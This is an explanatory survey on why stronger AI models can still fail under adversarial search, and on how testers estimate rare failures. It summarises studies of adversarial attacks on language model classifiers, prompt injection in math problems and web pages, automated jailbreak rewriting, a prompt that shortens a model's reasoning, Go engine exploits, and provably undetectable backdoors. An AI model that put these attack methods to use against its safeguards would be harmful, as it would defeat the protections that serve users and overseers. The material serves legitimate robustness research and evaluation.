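On the word-length task, the largest model made a third as many ordinary errors as the smallest, yet it was no harder to attack. On film reviews, it made far fewer ordinary errors and was also much harder to attack. Among the Qwen models, size seemed to help on film reviews but not on spam. Howe and colleagues conclude that size alone does not reliably protect a model.

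Success rates followed a more regular pattern when the attacker spent more computation. If ρ is the success rate and κ the computation spent, the results lay roughly on a line of the form

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log κ + b.

While the success rate ρ is small, it is roughly proportional to κᵃ, where κ is the computation spent on the attack. Doubling the computation then multiplies the success rate by about 2ᵃ, so a model that looks safe against a short attack may fail when the same attack runs for longer.

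Attacks needed more steps to succeed against larger Pythia models, but a similar number against Qwen models of different sizes. Each step takes more computation on a larger model, so the total computation rose with size in both families. Even so, on the spam task, an attack on a Pythia model succeeded half the time using about a millionth of the computation spent on the model's initial training. The ring adversary in Go needed 14% of KataGo's training computation, but its developers could reuse it in every game, whereas the attacker here must repeat the computation for each input.

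### Training against the attacks

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on successful attacks, which made them much harder to fool. On several tasks the attacks' success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds took it below 5% for models of every size. The larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of protection.

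How much training on failures helps against other attacks depends on which failures developers use. Howe and colleagues trained models on failures produced by random strings, then attacked them with the guided method. The attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. The training helped larger models less. Training only on failures found by random testing may therefore give little protection against a guided search, especially for larger models.

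Training against the guided attack also helped against the weaker attack, which built up its strings by trying candidates. It also helped, mainly in larger models, when the attacker moved the string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through. It did not reliably help models of any size when the attacker put the string at the start. KataGo's developers similarly stopped one attack with a patch, but a variant still worked.

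To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding on 2% of inputs as the defender trains more. Suppose the attacker's cost A grows with the defender's cost D as

A ∝ Dˢ.

If s is 1, the attacker must double its compute whenever the defender does to keep the same success rate. In the main comparison, s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker needed less than twice as much compute each time the defender doubled its own. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times more compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times more.

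For a model of fixed size, the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. However, larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of defensive training, which shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues. The trend comes from particular attacks on classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters, so it is a weak basis for predicting the behaviour of much larger systems.

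### More time to reason

Developers can also give a model more computation when it answers, much as a game engine can take more look-ahead steps. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. The models received no extra training against the attacks.

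In the simplest tests, the models had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus 1. More effort raised the attacker's success rate, but for any fixed amount of effort the rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page the models had to read.

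Attack success did not always fall steadily as the model reasoned more. When the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, success first rose with more reasoning, apparently because a model that reasoned very little could not follow the attacker's pattern. An attacker with access to the model's internals remained quite effective at the longest reasoning times tested, if it controlled enough of the input.

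When the attacks sought harmful information, more reasoning made the models substantially more robust to 35 known tricks for getting round a model's rules, taken from social media and research papers. But an automated attacker that rewrote its request after each failure succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity than to a lack of robustness, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent from its request. The model's policy might then allow an answer that the grader counted as a successful attack.

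Another experiment measured search effort directly. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. The researchers collected 20 successful attacks at each level and then tried each attack at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
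| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The average number of attempts needed to find a successful attack about doubled from the lowest level to the highest, which is a modest obstacle for a determined person. The estimate is also imprecise. If attempts succeed independently with a constant probability, an average based on 20 successes has a standard error of just over 20%. The three middle levels are then indistinguishable, and the lowest and highest differ by about two standard errors.

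Longer reasoning did not help on every input either. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs where the model reasoned longest than on inputs where it reasoned a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might learn to cause. They also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool.

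Later work narrows down when longer reasoning helps. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that it can also benefit smaller open models, but that it consistently made them less robust when the intermediate reasoning steps were accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust, and that model size does not explain the difference. Its hypothesis is that reasoning helps more the closer the parts of an attacked input are to the model's training data. If so, some training on attacked inputs would make later reasoning more effective.

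### From wrong answers to contradictions

Howe and colleagues and Zaremba and colleagues measured wrong or unwanted outputs, not contradictions, so one cannot read their success rates as violation rates.

Howe and colleagues' classifier results carry over most directly to consistency testing. Each successful attack adds text to an input and changes the model's answer. This is a consistency violation if the added text leaves the correct answer unchanged, which the researchers guaranteed for two of their tasks and checked by hand on samples for the others. Their success rate differs from a violation rate because they counted only changes from right to wrong. A consistency tester would count changes in either direction and would not need to know which answer was right.

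The mathematics attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini count as contradictions only if the model solves the same problem correctly without the attacker's text. They are also harder than a search for contradictions needs to be, because the attacker had to make the model give the wrong answer 42, whereas a consistency tester can use any two incompatible answers. A success rate near zero for these attacks therefore does not show that contradictions are equally hard to find.

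The failures on harmful requests are the least applicable to consistency checks. When an attacker's rewrite changes a request's intent, the two requests are no longer equivalent, and different answers to them may both be right. A strict consistency check excludes such pairs, so longer reasoning might help more with strict checks than it did against rewritten requests, but these experiments did not test that.

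None of these studies tests increasingly capable language models on one logical rule, such as negation or Bayes' rule, and measures both how often the models break it on sampled inputs and how much searching it takes to find a violation. Fluri and colleagues compared random and guided choices of input on the same check, but only for one classifier. Howe and colleagues come closest, because they ran random and guided attacks on the same tasks across many model sizes. Even their random attack did not always become less effective as models grew. On the word-length task, more random attempts typically raised the success rate more steeply against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones.

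## Why can the rate fall without the reachable failures disappearing?

At least four explanations could account for why a better model can still fail under search. Errors can be very rare and still lie close to almost every input. Training may rarely have included the inputs where errors occur. The model may have learned a rule that is nearly always right. A search can also use information that random sampling ignores. All four explanations can be true at once, but they make different predictions about stronger models.

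### Rare errors can be close by

The geometric explanation comes from work on image classifiers. Take a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and make noisy copies of it, shifting every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Suppose the classifier gets a fraction m of these copies wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked how far a typical noisy copy is from the nearest error. A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, sets a limit. If m is below one half,

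median distance ≤ −s Φ⁻¹(m),

where Φ⁻¹(m) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction m of the area to its left. That point is negative here, so the minus sign makes the limit positive. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The theorem holds for any classifier. For a given error rate, errors are farthest away when they all lie beyond a single flat boundary, and their distance then equals the limit.

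| Share of noisy copies that are errors | Limit on the median distance | Limit when s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33s | 0.23 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75s | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00s | 0.60 |

Between the first row and the last, the error rate falls by a factor of ten million, but the limit rises by a factor of only 2.6.

The noise moves the picture much further than this, by about s√n for a picture with n pixel values. The small colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 3,072 values, so noise with s = 0.1 moves them about 5.54. Even at an error rate of one in a billion, half the noisy copies have an error within 0.60, about a ninth of that distance. Random noise still almost never hits an error, because it spreads its movement over thousands of directions and only a tiny part of it points towards the boundary.

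Ford and colleagues used a guided search to estimate these distances for five networks and found them close to the limit. Training on adversarial images pushed the errors further away on CIFAR-10, mainly by reducing the error rate in noise. But a network trained the same way on handwritten digits resisted small changes better without making fewer errors in noise.

A change too small for a person to notice should not change a picture's label, so a correctly labelled picture and a nearby error together fail a consistency check. If stronger classifiers stay near the limit on how far away errors can be at a given error rate, their errors will move farther away as the rate falls, but slowly. To double the distance allowed at an error rate of 1 in 100, developers would have to cut the rate to about 1 in 600,000.

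### Twenty million correct answers

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A network classifies points in 500 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, their network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then started from random points and repeatedly moved each one a little in the direction that most increased the network's error, keeping it on its own sphere. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

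The errors were on the spheres, so the random test could in principle have drawn them. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − m)/√n, where m is the error rate and n is the number of dimensions. The bound is 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million, and still only 0.41 for a rate of 10⁻²⁰, which is too low for any random test to detect in practice.

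A simpler network in the same study computes a weighted sum of the squares of a point's 500 coordinates and answers "inner sphere" if the sum is below 1. It is right everywhere only if all 500 weights lie between about 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. A random point's length is spread fairly evenly over its coordinates, so the sum comes out near the average weight, and weights that are too high offset those that are too low. A search can instead choose a point with more of its length in the coordinates whose weights are out of range. After training on a million examples, 325 of the 500 weights were out of range, yet the network made no errors on another 20 million random points.

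The researchers also started this network with every weight in range, so it had no errors, and then trained it further. Its average loss, the quantity that training minimises, kept falling. Yet after 1,000 training steps a search could find errors again, because training had increased the network's confidence on typical points by sacrificing accuracy in a few unusual directions.

The theorem limits how far away errors can be if there are any, but it does not imply that there must be some. With fresh data throughout training, the simple network got every weight right and had no errors left. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors in the larger network either. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports a different method that, after training on a modest amount of data, classifies the two spheres almost perfectly even under attack.

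Errors may also be able to lie much farther away in natural data than on spheres at the same error rate. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay an average of 6.59 away. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so a network could make about as many mistakes with those mistakes five times farther away. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the effect on image datasets and concluded that geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are weak. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier exists in constructed cases where each class occupies only a small region of the input space. A recent theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), answers "likely not by itself" to the question of whether the sphere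 result explains adversarial examples in practice.

Ford and colleagues avoid part of this objection because the noise they add is Gaussian whatever the photographs look like. But their theorem then applies to the noisy copies, not the clean photographs.

### Boards and sentences

Nobody can move a Go stone by a hundredth of a point or change a word by 1%. For such inputs, the natural distance is the number of entries that differ. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the geometric argument to this case, provided that the entries vary independently of one another. A standard inequality then limits the average distance to the nearest error to

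√(n ln(1/m) / 2)

changed entries, where n is the number of entries and m is the error rate.

A Go board has 361 points. If their contents were independent, an error rate of 1% would guarantee that positions are on average within about 29 changes of an error, and a rate of one in a million would guarantee an average within about 50. Changing that many points would usually change who is winning. Lan and colleagues fooled KataGo with one or two extra stones, so this argument cannot account for their result. The argument is stronger for very long inputs. With 100,000 independent entries, an error rate of one in a million guarantees that inputs are on average within about 830 changes of an error, which is less than 1% of the input. But the words in a document are not independent, and neither are the stones on a board.

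These theorems limit the distance to the nearest error, but that error can still be hard to find. Finding the nearest error of a neural network is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But for inputs with independent entries, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives a method that finds nearby errors in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the input length, as long as errors make up a constant share of all inputs. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) strengthens that result, but notes that it does not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

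### Places that training hardly visits

Training corrects the mistakes it encounters. If a region of inputs has probability q under the training distribution, then N independent training examples include about Nq from that region. The chance that they include none is

(1 − q)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Nq).

Training misses the region less than 1% of the time when Nq is 5, and 99% of the time when Nq is 0.01. The model may still behave correctly in a region that training missed because of what it learned elsewhere, but if it is wrong there, training does not correct it.

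Suppose a model is wrong in a million separate regions, each with a probability of 10⁻¹², and trains on a billion examples. The expected number of training examples in each region, Nq, is then 0.001, so training misses about 999,000 of the regions. Training on ten times as much data would still miss about 990,000. The extra data would also correct errors in more common regions, so the overall error rate could fall substantially. The remaining regions add only about one error per million examples to that rate. A test set drawn from the same distribution would probably miss them too, since it is usually much smaller than the training set.

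In self-play, the engine's own play determines q. If neither copy of the engine has learned to set a particular trap, the trap almost never appears in the training games, though an adversary can make it appear in nearly every game. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to find the easy exploits and train them away, leaving those that are harder to discover. Tseng and colleagues showed that a transformer also has the ring weakness, and they name self-play as a likely remaining cause. Training only against an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may give an engine little incentive to explore unusual strategies.

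For the ring itself, Nq is above 1. David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimates in comments on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that large rings that are not already safe arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. Even if the true figure were 0.01%, ten million games would contain about a thousand of them. KataGo's training had probably included such rings, but too rarely for it to be worth using some of the network's limited capacity to judge them correctly. Wu reports that many of the network's evaluations of ring positions had changed dramatically after about two months in which a few tenths of a percent of the training games started from such positions.

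This supports the coverage explanation, but training on more examples did not eliminate the failures. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, in which 18% of the target's training games were against the latest adversary. The target learned to win more than 95% of those games, yet new ring attacks still beat it. To a human, the variants look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against.

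On this account, stronger models should lose their failures roughly in order from most to least common in training. The remaining failures will be rare in ordinary use, but they can become more frequent when somebody changes which inputs the model receives. Developers can add training examples for a weakness they know about, but not for one that nobody has found.

### A rule that is almost always right

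Wu suspects that KataGo counts the same liberties repeatedly around a ring, which may explain why examples of some rings did not protect it from others. The network may have learned to pass a running total from stone to stone, a rule that gives the right count when a group branches like a tree and fails only on rings. A correct method must track what it has already counted, which takes more memory and is harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers can recognise the whole shape.

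If the simple rule works in more than 99.9% of games, training puts little pressure on the network to replace it. Wu was over 70% confident in this general explanation but had no direct proof. He had tried ring positions on three other engines trained independently of KataGo, and all three misjudged them badly.

Wang and colleagues compared the internal activity of KataGo's network on a closed ring with its activity on the same position changed by one stone to open the ring. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Training on ring positions had changed the same channels in a similar way. These results are consistent with a localised fault, but they do not show that the fault lies in counting liberties.

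One wrong rule can produce a huge number of failures that are rare in ordinary use. Rings can have many sizes, shapes and locations, and each arrangement of the other stones makes a different position. Yet someone who understands the rule can produce examples at will, as the human player who learned the ring attack did. In *Beyond the Board*, Wu puts little weight on which variant a particular adversary finds.

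The main difficulty for Wu's account is that the transformer engine has the same weakness, even though it can relate distant parts of the board directly. The engine might still have learned the same shortcut from games with few rings. The two-stone gift is harder to explain this way because it involves no ring.

Another commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* describes how training could suppress attacks without teaching the missing concept. A network that loses to rings in the top left corner might learn to avoid them there. The adversary would then build rings in the top right, and with further training the network might learn to avoid those but forget to avoid the ones in the top left. The network could not avoid rings everywhere, because it would then play bad Go.

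A stronger model could lose the whole family of failures at once if it learns the right concept, or it could improve at everything else and keep all of them if it doesn't. Either way, the overall violation rate would hardly change, because these failures are so rare in ordinary use.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes a different internal cause. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts must overlap, and an input that strengthens one can disturb others. Larger networks have more dimensions, but they also represent more rare concepts, so the overlap may not decrease with size. The paper offers this as a conjecture about large models and does not test it on them.

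### When a search has something to follow

Whether anyone can reach a failure depends partly on whether the model's behavior on nearby inputs hints at it. Suppose k failures lie at random among M inputs, and the model behaves normally on all the others. Each normal answer then rules out one input and gives no other information about where the failures are. No search that relies on the model's answers can do better than trying inputs one by one without repeats, which takes (M + 1)/(k + 1) tries on average to find one. For a trillion inputs with a million failures, that is about a million tries, the same as for random sampling.

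The sphere network is close to the opposite case, because its outputs change smoothly and a small step towards an error makes the answer slightly worse. Searches of at most 1,000 steps from each starting point found errors that 20 million random points had missed. In chess, the genetic algorithm found severe violations only several times as often as random sampling did. One reason may be that moving a single piece can change an evaluation completely, so a large gap on one board only roughly predicts the gaps on neighbouring boards.

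The Go adversary started against weaker versions of KataGo because it would have had almost no signal to learn from if it had lost every game. KataGo's training method also helped, because it trains a network to predict details such as which player will own each point on the board, so the adversary could learn something even from a game it lost.

A search can also get stuck on a weak strategy. In the experiment by Tseng and colleagues, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the targets they trained on, which made those targets look robust. But the adversary from the last round beat all of those targets. The researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had settled on strategies that no small change would improve, although much better ones existed.

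Developers can accidentally remove the guidance that a search relies on and leave the failures in place. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences for image classifiers that had seemed to work because they made gradients vanish, so standard searches had no direction to follow. Other researchers had already shown that these defences did not make the classifiers more robust, and Ford and colleagues found that the defences did not reduce errors in random noise either.

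In an extreme case, a failure can be easy to trigger for the person who planted it even though no feasible test will let others find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can create such a flaw, under assumptions that cryptographers widely accept. For some training methods, the flaw stays hidden even from an inspector with the model's weights and training data. The result concerns deliberate sabotage and does not show that ordinary training produces such flaws.

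Capability alone therefore doesn't determine how hard the remaining failures will be to find. If a stronger model's failures are isolated, the effort needed to find one should rise about as fast as the violation rate falls. If the model still gives slightly worse answers near its failures, that effort can rise much more slowly.

### When the worst cases improve

Some results look like direct evidence that size protects a model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted a line to the results of image models and found that

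attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(number of parameters).

Each tenfold increase in size reduces the success rate by about 13 percentage points. Across the models, the rate ranged from near 50% to below 15%. However, it is an average over random perturbations, masks and standard collections of altered images, most of which do not adapt to the model being tested, so it is closer to a violation rate than to the result of a search. When Howe and colleagues ran searches against language models, size alone did not reliably protect the models.

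Cases where a search failed give stronger evidence for the optimistic view. With fifty look-ahead steps, KataGo made no severe misjudgements in eight of the 19 games that Lan and colleagues searched almost completely, and the simple sphere network stopped making errors entirely. Both cases are unusually favourable, because the Go search covered only positions with one or two added stones and the sphere network could represent the correct answer exactly. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* gives less reason for optimism about ordinary progress, finding that better results on clean data need not carry over to attacked data.

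Tseng and colleagues also suggest that a Go engine might become fully robust by training on a large enough collection of attacks. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation compared with finding it, and in their nine rounds the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. Building a large enough collection would require ways to find attacks with much less computation.

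## Can random sampling predict what a search will find?

Random sampling can predict what a much larger random sample will contain, often to within a factor of ten, even if the small sample contains no failures. It is much worse at predicting what a search will find outside the sampled distribution.

The prediction relies on near misses. If a tester records only whether each input produced a violation, a sample with no violations gives only the rule-of-three bound. Recording severity as well lets the tester measure how quickly cases become rarer as severity increases, and extend that trend beyond the sample.

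### Extending the tail of a sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for language models that nearly always refuse dangerous requests. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal a thousand times and then a harmful answer. They therefore gave each query a continuous measure of risk, the probability p that the model produces a particular harmful output in reply. They converted this probability into a score,

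ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and can take any value, so a forecast of ψ never turns into a probability above 1.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a simple form for the upper tail of many such scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a sample. The highest score among n queries should be close to the score that one query in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solved for the score:

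ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose the fitted line puts p at 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest query in 100 and at 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Because the line is straight, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would have a p of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

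They tested the method on Anthropic's 2024 Claude models, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. About 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, as did 86% of those that used 900 queries to predict the highest p among 90,000. Only 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

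The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average error was much smaller, at 0.06 powers of ten, for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

The forecasts were for samples at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the original, because checking them meant running the larger sample too. The small and large samples also came from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes.

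### Kinds of input that the sample lacks

A forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They defined risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

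Some of the error comes from chance in which inputs are sampled. With the usual way of fitting the line, this tends to make forecasts too high. The true tail may also bend away from a straight line, in either direction. The most serious problem arises when the sample misses a rare kind of input. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a kind that the model handles badly. A sample of 1,000 has about a 99% chance of including none of these, in which case the fitted line describes only the other prompts. A million prompts in deployment will include about ten of the rare kind.

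Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, a better formula can't make the forecasts accurate. They propose training the model so that its scores on rare inputs become easier to predict. In two artificial tests, a game in which a model must keep a password secret and a grid with rare traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, the median reduction for one small model was a factor of 3.3. The training compares forecasts with results on a large set of inputs, so it probably helps most with rare kinds of input already in that set.

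### Leela's largest gaps

Chess shows how much depends on the curve that a tester chooses. Fluri and colleagues published the share of positions at which Leela's evaluation changed by more than various amounts after its recommended move. Suppose a tester knew only the shares above 0.1 and 0.25 and wanted to predict the share above 0.75. One option is a power law in the severity s,

rate above s ≈ C × s⁻ᵏ.

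At 3,200 look-ahead steps, the two known shares are 0.5% and 0.03%, so k = log(0.5/0.03) ÷ log(0.25/0.1), or about 3.1. Since 0.75 is three times 0.25, the predicted share is 0.03% × 3⁻³·¹, or about 0.001%. The table repeats the calculation for the other settings.

| Look-ahead steps | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Predicted above 0.75 | Reported above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.019% | 0.03% |
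| 200 | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.011% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.009% | 0.01% |
| 800 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.004% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,600 | 1.0% | 0.06% | 0.002% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0% |

The power law predicts fairly well up to 800 steps, though its predictions are somewhat low at 100 and 200. At 1,600 and 3,200 steps, it predicts violations that the sample did not contain.

How much this mismatch matters depends on the sample size. Fluri and colleagues say they used 400,000 positions for the recommended-move check, but don't give a number for each amount of look-ahead. The results at 400 steps match their main results exactly, so the other settings probably used the same positions. The paper reports very small shares as "<0.01%", so 0% presumably means no cases.

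On that reading, the power law predicts about four cases at 3,200 steps, but the sample had none. With four expected, a sample would contain none about 2% of the time. Rounding in the published shares could lower the expected number to 2.5, which would raise that chance to 8%. The evidence is stronger at 1,600 steps, where the law predicts about eight cases, or at least six after allowing for rounding. The chance that a sample would contain none is then below 0.2%.

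The most severe gaps therefore seem to be rarer at high look-ahead than the power law implies. An exponential curve, which falls by the same factor for each equal step in severity, matches the result at 3,200 steps but not at 400. Fitted to the same two points at 3,200 steps, it predicts about 0.01 cases in 400,000, which agrees with the result. At 400 steps it predicts about 0.15 cases, while the published share implies around 40. The tail changed shape as the engine got stronger, so a curve that worked on the weaker version would have been wrong about the stronger one.

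A curve fitted to the tail of a random sample can still predict search results better than the sample alone. For rotated and reflected boards at 1,600 steps, random sampling found gaps above 0.25 on 0.4% of boards and above 0.5 on 0.05%. A power law through these points predicts gaps above 1.0 on about three boards in 50,000. The random sample had none, but the genetic algorithm found at least one. The power law correctly suggested that such boards existed, but it did not show how quickly a search would find them.

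### Producing failures more often and correcting for it

A tester can avoid choosing a curve by using importance sampling, which means deliberately producing more failures and then correcting for the excess. Let D(x) be the probability of an input x under the original distribution and G(x) its probability under a new distribution that makes failures more likely. The tester draws inputs from G and counts each failure as D(x)/G(x) instead of 1. The average count per input is an unbiased estimate of the violation rate under D, provided that G can produce every failing input that D can.

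Suppose one input in a million fails, and G makes all the failing inputs 10,000 times more likely. Then about one in 100 draws from G fails. In 1,000 draws, the tester sees about ten failures and counts each as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 10 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need about a million draws to see one failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built two such distributions for very small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a particular token (a word or piece of a word) being the model's top prediction after a random text. One method made input tokens more likely the more they tended to favour the rare output. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could also find tokens that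 mattered only in combination.

The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion random samples, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 calls to the model. Both kinds of importance sampling did much better than ordinary sampling could. The token-by-token method was better on the smaller models, and the random walk was better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models responding more to interactions between tokens.

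More recent work applies the idea to larger models and realistic outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model would answer a given request harmfully. They changed the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, sampled replies from that version, and weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

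Their ordinary samples also show that testing one answer per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Given 313 harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) also uses a fixed prompt, but doesn't use an unsafe version of the model. It directs more of its sampling to partly written replies that look more likely to end in the rare event.

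Importance sampling depends on a search, so it does not really predict what a search will find. Wu and Hilton note that any method of finding inputs that make a model misbehave can be turned into an importance sampling estimate, as long as the tester can calculate D(x)/G(x). If the method finds no failures, the estimate is zero, even if failures exist.

### Multilevel splitting step by step

Multilevel splitting, the staged search that Webb and colleagues adapted for neural networks, also estimates the failure rate from the failures it finds. It requires a severity score and a failure threshold.

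1. Draw a batch of N inputs from D, and set the running estimate to 1.
2. Score every input. Set the current level to the score that the top tenth of the batch reach, or to the failure threshold if that is lower.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of the batch at or above the level.
4. If the level is the failure threshold, stop. The running estimate is the violation rate, and the inputs at or above the threshold are violations.
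5. If the running estimate has dropped below a chosen minimum, stop and report a rate of zero.
6. Otherwise, discard the inputs below the level and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
7. Make M small random changes to each copy, one after another. Undo any change that takes the score below the level. Accept the others with a probability that keeps inputs in the same proportions as under D.
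8. Return to step 2 with the new batch.

If three levels each keep a tenth of the batch and 40% of the last batch are failures, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000. This is an estimate of the rate under D because of the rule in step 7. The genetic algorithm used on Leela also copied and altered the most severe cases, but it had no such rule, so its hit rate doesn't estimate a violation rate.

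Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Random sampling with ten billion inputs missed the violations of eight properties. Splitting found violations of all 172 and reported zero for the rest. It usually took about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for random sampling.

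Webb and colleagues used batches of 10,000 and made 1,000 changes to each copy, so each level took about ten million evaluations. That is practical for a tiny network but not for a large language model. The method can also miss failures rarer than the minimum in step 5, and they warn that it may be unsuitable where an effective adversary chooses the inputs.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

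Wu and Hilton also looked for ways to estimate the failure rate without finding a single failure. Just before a language model outputs a token, it calculates a score for every possible token from a long list of numbers that represents its internal activity. Their method records this list for n random inputs and splits each list into two parts, one that most directly favours the rare output and one that holds the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial lists, or about 4.3 billion for 65,536 inputs, and counts how many would produce the rare output.

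The combinations are realistic only if the two parts vary independently, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. The method was less accurate than both kinds of importance sampling but more accurate than fitting a bell curve to the scores, which was barely better than guessing the same probability every time.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this method tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, while importance sampling often finds none and returns zero. They instead applied multilevel splitting to the internal activity. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method was more accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with the older method in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better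 because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about missing a dangerous failure might therefore prefer the older method, even though it is more biased.

Testers can sometimes estimate a violation rate even when no search would work. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-digit binary number. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a given number, but by treating the output as random, anyone can estimate that number's probability as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. With the sphere network, by contrast, a short search found errors that random sampling had missed. So even a tester who knows the exact violation rate can't tell from it how hard a search will be.

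### More draws and different inputs

Random sampling can predict how often a search will succeed if the search consists of repeated sampling. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) considers an attacker who tries each harmful request N times. Its method fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, to the success rates from a few attempts at each request. For large N, the share of requests that still fail after N attempts falls roughly as N⁻ᵅ, where α is the parameter that controls how many requests have a success rate near zero. With an α of 0.5, a hundred times more attempts would reduce that share by a factor of ten.

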